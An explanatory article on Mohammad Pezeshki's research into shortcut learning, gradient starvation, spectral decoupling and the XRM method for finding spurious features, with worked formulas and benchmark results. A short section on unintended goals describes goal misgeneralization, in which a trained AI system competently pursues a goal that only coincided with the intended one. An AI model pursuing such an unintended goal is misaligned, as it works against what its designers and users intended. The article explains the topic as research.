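# Mohammad Pezeshki's research on shortcut learning and its bearing on goal misgeneralization

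## Shortcuts, simplicity bias and unintended goals

Shortcut learning is a common failure of machine learning systems. During training, a model learns a pattern that happens to accompany the right answer. It scores well while the pattern holds and goes wrong when it doesn't. Researchers have found cases in image recognition, medical diagnosis and language processing. Some have asked why the usual training methods fix on certain predictive patterns and neglect others that would have worked at least as well. AI safety researchers have a related worry that a system that acts in the world may learn to pursue a goal that merely coincided with the intended one during training.

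Mohammad Pezeshki has looked for the cause of shortcuts in the training process. According to his own page, *Mohammad Pezeshki*, he studied computer engineering at Tehran Polytechnic and computer science at the Université de Montréal, and did his doctoral research under Guillaume Lajoie and Yoshua Bengio at Mila, the Montréal AI institute. In 2018 Remi Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki, Samira Shabanian, Aaron Courville and Bengio gave the name "gradient starvation" to an effect in which frequent features keep a network from learning rarer but equally informative ones (abstract on Mila's *mohammad pezeshki* page). The computer science bibliography dblp, in its entry *Mohammad Pezeshki*, lists a fuller theory of gradient starvation from 2020 and a 2021 study of simple ways to balance training data, by Badr Youbi Idrissi, Martín Arjovsky, Pezeshki and David Lopez-Paz. It also lists a 2023 method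 for discovering environments, by Pezeshki, Diane Bouchacourt, Mark Ibrahim, Nicolas Ballas, Pascal Vincent and Lopez-Paz, and a paper on the harms of memorization, by Reza Bayat, Pezeshki, Elvis Dohmatob, Lopez-Paz and Vincent, which appeared at a conference in 2025. By November 2025 Pezeshki had moved to FAIR, Meta's AI research laboratory. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) gives that affiliation and examines when a smaller training set beats a larger one. It was one of his two papers at the ICLR conference in April 2026 (Mila, 2026). The other concerns the pretraining of language models, and both had circulated as preprints in 2025.

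### How training settles on the wrong feature

A much-used example of shortcut learning is a program that has to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most photographs of cows show them on pasture, and most photographs of camels show them in the desert. *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) traces the example to work by Beery and colleagues in 2018.

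The program is a neural network, a function f with a very large number of adjustable parameters θ. It takes in the pixels of a photograph and puts out a raw score, or logit, from which the label follows. Standard training, which goes by the name of empirical risk minimization (ERM), looks for the parameters that make the average error on the n training examples as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

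Here xᵢ is a photograph, yᵢ is its correct label, and ℓ measures how far the output is from that label. The search uses gradient descent, which computes at each step how a small change in each parameter would alter L, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers L fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual variant, estimates this direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

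Nothing in the formula refers to animals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of the cows in the training set stand on grass and 95 percent of the camels on sand. A rule that responds only to the color of the ground is right 95 percent of the time, and about as often on a test set drawn at random from the same collection. If the match between animal and ground were perfect, average error would be no reason to prefer a rule based on the animal to one based on the ground. Bell and Wang point out more generally that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly, and that developers have only limited control over which of them the optimization finds.

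A model that has learned to recognize cows by the grass under them can fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach. This difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on is called a distribution shift. A feature is any pattern in the input that a model can use to make predictions. The animal's shape is a core feature because it still predicts the right answer after the shift. The color of the ground predicts the answer only in the training photographs, so it is a spurious feature.

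### What counts as a shortcut

Machine learning researchers had met this problem many times under many names before Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued, in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, that many seemingly separate failures had one underlying form. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as those of the real world. Their classification distinguishes shortcuts from other bad rules by where they fail.

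Geirhos and colleagues illustrate it with a toy task, telling stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network of three fully connected layers learned to classify these images and new ones with the same layout. When they put the objects in other positions, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned to classify the objects by their position.

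| Kind of rule | Training images | New images of the same sort | Systematically different images | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | fails | fails | fails | "Star" wherever there is a white pixel |
| Overfitting | works | fails | fails | Recall of individual training images |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | Position of the object |
| Intended | works | works | works | Shape of the object |

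An ordinary benchmark tests only the first two columns of results, so the last two rows look the same on it. Moons were also smaller than stars, so counting white pixels would have worked too, until somebody varied the sizes. The outcome depended partly on the network. A convolutional network could not have used the location shortcut, because it applies the same operations at every position in an image.

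Their medical example is a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system with near-perfect accuracy, for instance from a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the scan. Since pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone, while learning little about the disease. Geirhos and colleagues doubt that more data would fix this, because large datasets also have systematic biases.

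The definition depends on what the designer intended, and Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that a network could not possibly infer this from the star and moon images. Later writers have tried to define the terms more precisely. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a taxonomy from a group based in Darmstadt, starts from a task and the set of input features relevant to solving it in the intended way. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, however strong it is. It becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it.

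The taxonomy also separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by data collection. Waterbirds appear over water more often than landbirds do, so the correlation between background and species exists in the world. If a photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and none of the others, the collection process created that correlation. Better sampling could remove the signature correlation, but it would not change the natural one between waterbirds and water. If the task were to classify habitats, the water would be the relevant feature and the bird the spurious one in the same images.

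Researchers still use the word "spurious" loosely. Bell and Wang surveyed 200 papers, analyzed 65 of them closely, and found four different grounds for calling a correlation spurious. The hospital token meets all four: it is irrelevant to the state of the lungs, it does not generalize to new hospitals, no physician would diagnose from it, and relying on it could harm patients. Other correlations meet only some of these grounds. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, so a statistician would call their correlation spurious, yet it is stable and would work quite well for prediction. Defining core and spurious features by what holds in new conditions, as with the cow on the beach, emphasizes generalization. Researchers also use different names for the problem. The full title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious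 Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) adds a fourth name, "group-distributional non-robustness".

### The preference for simple features

Classifying failures does not explain why a network learns the shortcut when the intended rule was also available. One possible explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on simple features even when complex ones predict as well or better. Theorists had mostly considered this tendency beneficial, since it helps to explain why very large networks do not simply overfit. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) set out to measure its harms, which required data in which they knew exactly how simple each feature was.

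They built the data from one-dimensional blocks. In a linear block, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold separates them. In a "5-slab" block, positive and negative examples alternate in five separate bands, and a classifier needs a boundary of four linear pieces. They measure a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces needed to achieve the best possible accuracy. One of their main datasets has 50 dimensions, one linear and 49 with five slabs each, and each dimension perfectly predicts the label on its own.

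They also made a version with real images by stacking handwritten digits from MNIST above small color photographs from CIFAR-10. Each image in one class is a zero above a car, and each image in the other is a one above a truck. The digit is the simple feature, and the vehicle is the complex one. The training set had 50,000 of these stacked images.

To find out which feature a trained network used, Shah and colleagues randomized one part of the input at a time. They replaced that part with the same part of another randomly chosen example, which removed its connection to the label. They then used AUC to measure how well the network's scores separated the two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. AUC fell to 0.5 when they randomized the simple feature but stayed at 1.0 when they randomized all the complex features. The pattern was the same on the slab data and the stacked images.

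The word "bias" understates these results. A network that relied mostly on the digit and slightly on the vehicle would have had an intermediate score. These networks did not use the vehicle at all, nor did they use 49 predictive features in the slab data. Changing the complex features hardly affected the raw scores, so a network could be highly confident about an image in which the vehicle contradicted the digit.

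The preference also persisted when it reduced accuracy. In another dataset, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature noisy by placing 10 percent of the examples in an uninformative band around zero. A classifier that uses only this feature can reach at most 95 percent accuracy, while one that uses the slab features can reach 100 percent. The networks still relied on the noisy linear feature. This suggests that a model may take a shortcut even when the alternative is more accurate.

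Two standard remedies, ensembles and adversarial training, did not help on these datasets. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained networks, which adds nothing if they have all learned the same simple feature. Adversarial training uses inputs that an algorithm has slightly altered to cause errors. One might have expected this to work, since a boundary that uses all the features lies further from the data and is harder to cross with a small alteration.

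It is less certain how far this carries over to ordinary data. Shah and colleagues proved a version of the result for networks with one hidden layer on a simplified dataset, and conjecture that it extends to other data and domains. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) explains that experimenters lacked a general and rigorous definition of a feature, so they had to use artificial data whose features were easy to define. In a natural photograph, for example, nobody can count the linear pieces needed to identify a cow. The paper supplies a definition, again for networks with one hidden layer.

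Simplicity probably explains only part of shortcut learning. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models also tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones, and on some datasets they learn a spurious correlation that is no easier to learn than the relevant one.

Geirhos and colleagues had named and classified the failure, and Shah and colleagues had isolated a preference that could produce it. Neither group explained how training makes that preference nearly absolute. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021) proposed that learning a strong feature removes the training signal needed to learn a weaker one. They claim only modest novelty. In a web article that accompanies the paper, also titled *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki calls the rationale behind the behavior well known and says that the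 notions of a feature and its learning speed had remained vague.

### Unintended goals

All of these experiments concern classifiers, but Geirhos and colleagues already counted agent-based learning, where a system chooses actions, among the areas that shortcuts affect. Agents can fail in a different way, called goal misgeneralization, in which a system whose training objective was correctly specified competently pursues an unintended goal in new conditions. The system keeps its abilities but directs them at something that had coincided with the intended goal only during training.

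As with the cow on the grass, the training data fit two rules and the system learned the one its designers did not want. But a classifier that mislabels a cow on a beach has only made a mistake, and an explanation of mistaken labels may not carry over to goals. None of Pezeshki's known publications addresses whether it does. His closest work to AI alignment is a 2025 paper with Bayat, Ali Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Sarath Chandar and Vincent, whose abstract, as listed by Mila, describes a way to steer a language model's behavior by modifying its internal activations while it runs. Other researchers have drawn the link between feature learning and unintended goals. Rohin Shah, one of those who have written about goal misgeneralization, is a different person from Harshay Shah, first author on the simplicity bias paper.

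## How learning one feature stops the learning of another

Pezeshki and his co-authors trace the neglect of useful features to the loss function. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss. Suppose that the label y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and that the network's raw output is ŷ. The loss on one photograph is then log(1 + e^(−m)), where m = yŷ is the margin. The margin is positive when the network is right and grows with its confidence. Differentiating the loss gives the size of the photograph's pull on the weights:

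1 / (1 + e^m)

A photograph's pull on the weights is 0.5 at a margin of m = 0 and about 0.007 at m = 5, roughly 75 times weaker. The same factor scales the photograph's effect on every weight, whichever feature that weight responds to. If the grass alone has brought a photograph to a margin of 5, the photograph hardly changes any weight, including those that could have come to respond to the animal's shape.

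A cow on a beach, by contrast, pulls strongly on the network's weights, because a network that relies on the ground misclassifies it. At m = −5, the pull is 0.993. If 95 percent of the animals stand on their usual ground and have a margin of 5, and the other 5 percent are exceptions with a margin of −5, the exceptions together pull about eight times as hard as the usual examples. Without exceptions, nothing replaces the signal lost once the network classifies the usual examples confidently. Much of the later disagreement about gradient starvation concerns what a network learns from the exceptions.

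### From frequent features to strong ones

Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out the effect for features that differ in frequency. Every example of one class contains a first feature, and a fraction p of them also contain a second. Neither feature ever appears in the other class, so either one settles the answer. Training stops once the network gives every example of the class a confidence of at least 1 − δ. Under further simplifying assumptions, its confidence in an example that contains only the second feature is then at most

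1 / (1 + e^(−p·log((1−δ)/δ)))

If the second feature appears in a tenth of the examples and training runs to 99.99 percent confidence, this ceiling on confidence is 72 percent. If the feature appears in one example in a hundred, the ceiling is 52 percent, barely above chance. Frequency alone would produce these ceilings, because the rarer feature gets fewer updates. The shared pull lowers confidence further, because examples with both features reach a high margin sooner and then stop contributing to the updates.

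Tachet des Combes and colleagues also trained a real network on photographs of cats and dogs, after making every dog picture brighter and every cat picture darker. It classified altered test pictures perfectly but got only 43.2 percent of the unaltered ones right. They concluded that brightness had kept the network from learning all other features, such as whiskers and edges. The test shows that the network relied on brightness but not that it had learned nothing else, a distinction that became important later.

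### The theorem of 2021

Pezeshki and colleagues replaced frequency with a more general notion of strength. They first simplify the network. When a network is extremely wide, its parameters barely move during training, and its outputs are nearly a linear function of them:

ŷ = Φ₀θ

Here θ and ŷ are the changes in the parameters and outputs from their starting values. The matrix Φ₀ has a row for each training example and a column for each parameter. Each entry is the rate at which that example's output changes with that parameter at the start of training.

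The next step defines a feature. Multiply each row of Φ₀ by its label, collected in the matrix Y, and apply a singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular directions of different sizes:

YΦ₀ = U S Vᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature. Its strength s is the matching entry of S, and the matching column of U gives its weight in each example. The network's response to the features is z = UᵀYŷ, which sums how much the outputs draw on each feature across all the examples. This definition of a feature is narrower than "a pattern in the input", and grass or the shape of a cow may not correspond to a single row of Vᵀ.

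Pezeshki and colleagues then add weight decay, a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ‖² that keeps the parameters small, and rewrite the problem with one unknown αᵢ for each example in place of the parameters. At the solution, αᵢ is exactly the pull 1/(1 + e^m) from the start of this account. With a learning rate η, the pulls evolve as

dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − (1/λ) α U S² Uᵀ ]

The matrix U S² Uᵀ couples the examples, so that the pull of one affects the pull of another. The coupling disappears if all features have the same strength, or if each feature occurs in only one example. To get the simplest case of starvation, they start from two examples with a feature each and mix a small amount δ of each feature into the other example. Their Theorem 2 covers this case. If s₁² is greater than s₂², then

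dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

where z₂* is the response to the second feature at the end of training. Strengthen the first feature, leave the second as it was, and the trained network responds less to the second. The reason is visible in the formula for the final response, z* = (1/λ)S²Uᵀα*. With s₂ fixed, z₂* can change only through the pulls, and a stronger first feature weakens the pull of the example that mainly carries the second. To first order the effect is proportional to δ, so it vanishes without coupling.

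The proof assumes a very wide network, two classes, and two weakly coupled features of unequal strength. Pezeshki and colleagues argue that with more features, the same reasoning applies to each pair. The conclusion is also weaker than the name "starvation" suggests, because the response to the second feature falls but need not reach zero.

Pezeshki and his colleagues trained an ordinary network with 500 hidden units to separate two interlocking crescents of points. When a straight line could not quite separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both axes. When the researchers moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them, the network learned an almost straight boundary and ignored the vertical axis. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalization and a different optimizer did not restore the curved boundary.

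### Spectral decoupling

The remedy changes one term. Instead of penalizing the parameters, spectral decoupling penalizes the raw outputs:

L = Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖ŷ‖²

In the linearized network, ‖ŷ‖² equals ‖SVᵀθ‖², so the penalty weighs on each direction in proportion to its squared strength. Repeating the derivation with this loss introduces a factor S⁻² that cancels S², and the coupling matrix drops out:

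dα/dt = η [ log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ ]

Each αᵢ now depends only on itself, whatever the original coupling. A network can lower its loss on an example by becoming more confident in a feature it already uses or by learning another one. The first option also raises its confidence on all the other examples with that feature, and so incurs a large penalty. With λ = 0.01, the loss on a single example, including the penalty, is lowest at a margin of about 3.4. Beyond that, the penalty rises faster than the original loss falls.

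Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on ordinary networks, outside the very wide regime of the proof.

| Test | Standard training | Spectral decoupling | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, color reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% | 73.0% after training on grayscale digits |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.35% | 83.24% | 87.78% with Group DRO, which needs gender labels |
| CIFAR-10, images under attack | 30.1% | 67.7% | about 93% for both on unaltered images |

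In Colored MNIST, the network has to tell the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. Color agrees with the label 90 percent of the time in one part of the training data and 80 percent in another, but only 10 percent of the time in the test data. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, which limits any rule based on shape to 75 percent accuracy. Two established methods, invariant risk minimization and risk extrapolation, reached 67.1 and 68.7 percent. Both need the training data divided into environments, subsets that differ in how color relates to the label. Spectral decoupling did about as well with all the training data pooled.

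The network trained with the penalty still used color. On blank images with only the reversed color, it scored 9.4 percent, the same as the standard network trained without the penalty. The standard network was completely confident in its wrong answers, but the penalized one was less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the color when both were present.

Pezeshki and colleagues used the test environment to choose the settings for all the methods. In the accompanying web article, Pezeshki concedes that this is "indeed cheating" and treats the scores only as a probe of what the networks rely on. But the best time to switch on the penalty coincided with the start of ordinary overfitting, so researchers might be able to find that time without the test data. Colored MNIST is also imperfect evidence for starvation, because color is a better predictor than shape during training and a statistically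 ideal classifier would use it too.

The network classifies the hair in CelebA's celebrity portraits as blond or dark. Blond men make up only 0.85 percent of the training images. Standard training reached 94.61 percent accuracy on average and 40.35 percent on the worst group, the blond men. Spectral decoupling lowered average accuracy by three points and more than doubled worst-group accuracy. This version of the method pulls the outputs toward a target value instead of toward zero, with a separate penalty and target for each class. Pezeshki and colleagues chose these four settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires knowing which pictures show men.

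The attack on CIFAR-10 altered images in the same way adversarial training does. The large gain would be expected if the network used more features, but it is only indirect evidence about which features the network learned.

### When starvation helps

Starvation may also have benefits. Tachet des Combes and colleagues suggested that it might help explain why large networks generalize at all, because a network that focuses on frequent features ignores the quirks of individual examples. Pezeshki and colleagues conjecture that it protects against overfitting when the dominant features are the same in training and in use. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a related result: in regression, the amount of regularization that minimizes error on data like the training data leaves the model partly dependent on the spurious feature.

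Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate when starvation does harm with a thought experiment that Parascandolo and colleagues published in 2020. A network is trained on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. It can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows, and either gives perfect results on the book. Other researchers would add a second book with different markings, so that only the chess is common to both. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that a single book already contains everything needed to learn chess. They think learning the arrows is harmful only because training then gives the network no incentive to learn anything more.

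In a 2022 paper with Amartya Mitra, Bengio and Lajoie, Pezeshki returned to the different speeds at which networks learn features. They studied double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. They attribute the second fall to slow features, which the network begins to fit when it is already overfitting the fast ones.

### Margins and availability

Spectral decoupling can work even if the theory behind it is wrong or incomplete. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed such a case in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their data have one coordinate that always equals the label, a shortcut that matches the label 90 percent of the time but is ten times larger than the first coordinate, and 298 coordinates of noise. A linear model trained on 1,000 examples fitted them all, but it scored below 40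 percent when the shortcut was reversed, even after 50,000 passes through the data.

Puli and colleagues attribute this to gradient descent on cross-entropy, which drifts toward the max-margin solution, the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. An input ten times larger needs only a tenth of the weight, so the shortcut needs little. The shortcut gets the exceptions wrong, but the model can fit those using their noise, in effect memorizing them. They prove that this combination can require less total weight than relying on the perfect feature. A picture of a cow on a beach can therefore strongly influence training while the network still learns nothing useful about cows.

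The 2021 theory doesn't cover this case, because its theorem requires training examples to be nearly perpendicular to one another and many pairs in these data overlap heavily. Spectral decoupling still raised test accuracy to 100 percent. Puli and colleagues attribute this to its penalty, which pushes every example toward the same margin. In this task, only the perfect feature can give ordinary examples and exceptions the same margin. Three other losses they designed to encourage uniform margins also worked.

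On CelebA, they measured a worst-group accuracy of 81.4 percent with spectral decoupling, close to the original result. But their standard baseline reached 72.8 percent after they tuned its learning rate and weight decay, which reduced the advantage of spectral decoupling from the original 43 points to about 9. Each accuracy is an average of only two runs, and the baseline's varied widely between them.

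The two explanations are closer than this dispute suggests. Theorem 2 describes the end point of training as well as its early course, and with very light weight decay that end point approaches the max-margin solution. The explanations differ mainly on what happens to the exceptions. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) adds some evidence on this. In networks trained on Colored MNIST with a high learning rate, reliance on color built up within a neuron until a large update reset it. The paper tentatively attributes these updates to mistakes on images whose color contradicted the label.

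Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) say in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that the notion of strength confounds a feature's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, with its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. This objection applies less to the formal definition of strength than to the informal use of the word. Multiplying rows by +1 or −1 leaves singular values unchanged, so s does not depend on the labels, and predictivity enters through U. But Theorem 2 varies only s, so it cannot show how much extra availability makes up for a given loss of predictivity.

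Hermann and colleagues measured that trade-off. In one experiment, the core feature predicted the label correctly 90 percent of the time and the shortcut 85 percent, but the shortcut was 64 times larger in the input. Networks relied on the shortcut more than an ideal classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it more than shallower ones. An image network showed the same bias when the less predictive of two colored shapes covered more pixels. Linear models had almost no bias, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The likely reason is that these inputs contained no separate noise that a linear model could use to memorize the exceptions.

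### Unlearned or unused

In all these experiments, researchers infer from a network's answers what it has learned. A network that classifies birds by the background may never have learned to recognize the bird, or it may recognize the bird but give that information too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found a way to distinguish these cases. They train a network as usual, freeze everything except the final layer, and train a new final layer on a small set of examples in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common. The new layer can only reweight what the network already computes, so if accuracy recovers, the network must have already learned the core feature.

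On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 percent. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds, it rose from 74.9 to 92.9 percent. Even a network whose Waterbirds training images included no birds on mismatched backgrounds classified birds on plain gray with about 94 percent worst-group accuracy. These networks had already been trained on the large ImageNet collection, and might have learned to recognize birds there.

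Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Harshay Shah and colleagues, with a simple digit above a more complex picture. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 percent of the images, a new classifier could recover the complex feature almost perfectly. When the digit always matched the label, the networks scored zero on images whose halves disagreed, but a new classifier could still recover the complex feature if the lower picture was another digit or a piece of clothing. Recovery failed when the digit always matched and the lower picture was a car or truck, as in the experiments of Shah and colleagues.

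One would expect this pattern from the calculation of the pull. If one example in a hundred breaks the correlation, that can leave enough signal for the network to learn the core feature, although the final layer still gives more weight to the easy one. Strict starvation, where the network does not learn the core feature at all, seems to require a nearly perfect correlation and a large gap in difficulty. On many standard benchmarks, the network learns the core feature but underuses it.

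*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a mathematical analysis of a two-layer network, without the linear approximation that Pezeshki and colleagues needed. The correct label depends on whether two inputs differ, so neither input is informative alone, while a third input matches the label in most examples. The network learns the third input first, and exponentially fast. The resulting large margins on the examples where that input matches the label then slow all further learning. If the share of examples where it doesn't match shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows, accuracy on them also tends to zero, even with enough data to learn the correct rule had the shortcut been absent. If the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually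 learns the correct rule as well, in a separate group of neurons, without losing the shortcut.

*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the term "gradient starvation" for a different effect in transformers, the networks behind language models. It argues that syntax dominates the gradient because the loss curves more sharply in the directions that encode syntax. The argument approximates the loss by a quadratic function, in which progress along one direction doesn't change the gradient along another. It therefore explains why a network would learn semantics late, but not why learning syntax would stop it from learning semantics.

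Retraining the last layer also has a limit. Earlier studies had reported gains even when the new layer was trained on data as unbalanced as the original set, which suggested that the method required no knowledge of the spurious feature. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested this on four image and text benchmarks in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Retraining improved greatly on standard training when the held-out data had a better balance of groups than the training data, but brought no improvement when the balance was the same. Two variants that seemed to work without group labels turned out to rebalance the groups implicitly. A network may well contain the right feature, but someone still has to find examples that break the spurious pattern to bring that feature into use.

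## Finding spurious features from a model's mistakes on unseen examples

Finding the examples that break a spurious pattern usually requires human labels. In Waterbirds, about 95 percent of the 4,795 training pictures show a bird on its usual background. Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups, the smallest of which has only 56 pictures.

Group distributionally robust optimization (GroupDRO), which Sagawa and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces the average loss of standard training with the loss of the worst group:

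L(θ) = max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g examples in group g. During training, the method keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. Using it on Waterbirds requires someone to label the background of every picture. These labels are expensive, and a person may not notice the pattern that misleads a network.

### Balancing the groups

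Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested whether balancing the groups would work as well as GroupDRO. They either discarded examples until every group was as small as the smallest (subsampling) or drew examples from small groups more often (reweighting). They used Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. In CivilComments, a model identifies toxic online comments, and toxicity is more common in comments that mention a demographic identity.

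Across four datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 80.5 percent for GroupDRO, 78.8 for subsampling, 78.4 for reweighting and 73.5 for standard training. GroupDRO's lead over subsampling came entirely from MultiNLI, where GroupDRO scored 78.0 percent and subsampling 68.9. On the other three datasets, subsampling averaged 82.2 percent and GroupDRO 81.3. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that negation words occur in too few MultiNLI examples to dominate training, so balancing hurts accuracy there more than it helps.

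In tests by Idrissi and colleagues, subsampling reached 89.1 percent on Waterbirds, the best result of any method they tried, even though it left only 224 pictures. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so the result fits the finding that a network often has learned the core feature but underuses it. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the remaining data.

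Subsampling's effect also lasts longer than reweighting's. In a linear problem without regularization, gradient descent approaches the max-margin solution regardless of how the examples are weighted, but discarding examples can change that solution. The deep networks behaved similarly. Without early stopping and with only weak weight decay, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average and reweighting lost 12.

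Group labels mattered most in the validation set, the held-out data researchers use to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points for every method. A method that needs group labels only for validation therefore leaves much of the problem unsolved.

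### Cross-risk minimization

Earlier methods for automatically finding the groups trained a first network and treated the examples it got wrong as likely exceptions. These methods depend on when training stops, because a network that trains for long enough memorizes the exceptions and no longer gets them wrong. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2024) shows that one such method reached 79 percent worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds if the first network stopped training at exactly the right moment, and 68 percent otherwise. Finding that moment required a validation set with group labels.

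Their alternative, cross-risk minimization (XRM), splits the training data at random into two halves and trains a "twin" network on each. It judges each example using the twin that did not train on it and so cannot have memorized it.

Ordinary twins would not make enough mistakes. Standard training on Waterbirds gets about 60 percent of the smallest group right, so the method would sort many exceptions in with the usual examples. XRM therefore makes the twins worse. At each training step, it looks at the class that the held-out twin predicts for an example and the probability p that the twin assigns to it. With K classes, it changes the example's label to the predicted class with probability

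(p − 1/K) · K/(K − 1)

With two classes, XRM changes a label to a twin's prediction with probability 2p − 1, where p is the twin's confidence in that prediction. Suppose the first twin is 90 percent sure that a waterbird standing on land is a landbird. With probability 0.8, XRM changes the label to "landbird", and the second twin, whose half of the data contains the picture, trains on the wrong label. The second twin then relies less on the bird and more on the background, so it makes more confident mistakes on the first twin's half and causes more labels there to flip. Pezeshki and colleagues call this an "echo chamber". Flips are rare at the start, when the predictions are close to chance and 2p − 1 is near zero.

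XRM also uses the number of flipped labels to choose its learning rate, weight decay and batch size. It tries several combinations and keeps the one that ends with the most labels changed from the originals. This requires no group labels, and on Waterbirds the runs with more flips led to higher worst-group accuracy later.

Finally, XRM compares the twins' predictions with the examples' original labels. Examples that both twins classify correctly form one environment, and those that at least one twin gets wrong form the other. The same rule works for validation examples, which neither twin was trained on. Combining the two environments with the class labels gives the groups that GroupDRO needs to train a new network.

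On Waterbirds, GroupDRO reached 67.3 percent worst-group accuracy with class labels only, 86.5 percent with human group labels and 88.1 percent with the groups from XRM. The respective averages over the four datasets that Idrissi and colleagues had used were 67.7, 80.5 and 80.4 percent. Human group labels served only to measure the final accuracy of the XRM models.

XRM's groups can work better than human-provided ones. In Colored MNIST, color predicts the label well in both human-defined environments, so GroupDRO, which guards against poor performance in the worse of the two, doesn't discourage a network from using color. It scored 10.1 percent once the colors were reversed. XRM separated out the digits with the unusual color, and with these groups GroupDRO scored 69.7 percent.

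Pezeshki and colleagues also tested XRM on stacked images like those of Harshay Shah and colleagues, in which the digit in the upper half matched the label 99 percent of the time. When the lower half was a car or truck, worst-group accuracy rose from 48.3 percent with standard training to 68.8 percent with XRM and GroupDRO. This was close to the 69.4 percent that GroupDRO achieved with the true groups. When the lower half was a piece of clothing, XRM and GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy from 50.7 to 86.7 percent.

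Other results were weaker. With subsampling instead of GroupDRO, the XRM groups gave 44.6 percent on CivilComments, against 71.1 with human labels. On DomainNet, a collection that includes photographs, paintings and sketches, a different training method averaged 42.0 percent with human environments and 35.9 with XRM's, still above the 31.7 of standard training. XRM's lead over competing methods is also uncertain. A version of *Discovering Environments with XRM* on OpenReview reports a four-dataset average of 79.4 percent for XRM and 79.8 for bias amplification, another method that uses no group labels.

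### How memorization hides the problem

XRM needs held-out examples because memorization hides a network's mistakes. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that memorization also helps cause them. Once a network that relies on the spurious feature has memorized the exceptions, the training examples where that feature predicts the wrong label, its training error falls to zero and it has no remaining error from which to learn the core feature. This happens in the example by Puli and colleagues. In gradient starvation, the examples that the spurious feature classifies correctly lose their influence on the weights, and memorization removes the influence of the exceptions too.

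They study this in a simplified version of the cow and camel problem. Each input has three parts:

x = (x_y, γx_a, ε)

The core feature x_y stands for the animal and depends only on the label y. The spurious feature x_a stands for the ground and depends on an attribute a, which equals y in a fraction ρ of the n training examples but in only half of the test examples. The factor γ makes the ground easier to learn. The last part, ε, is d random numbers of typical size σ, which vary between photographs and are unrelated to the animal and the ground.

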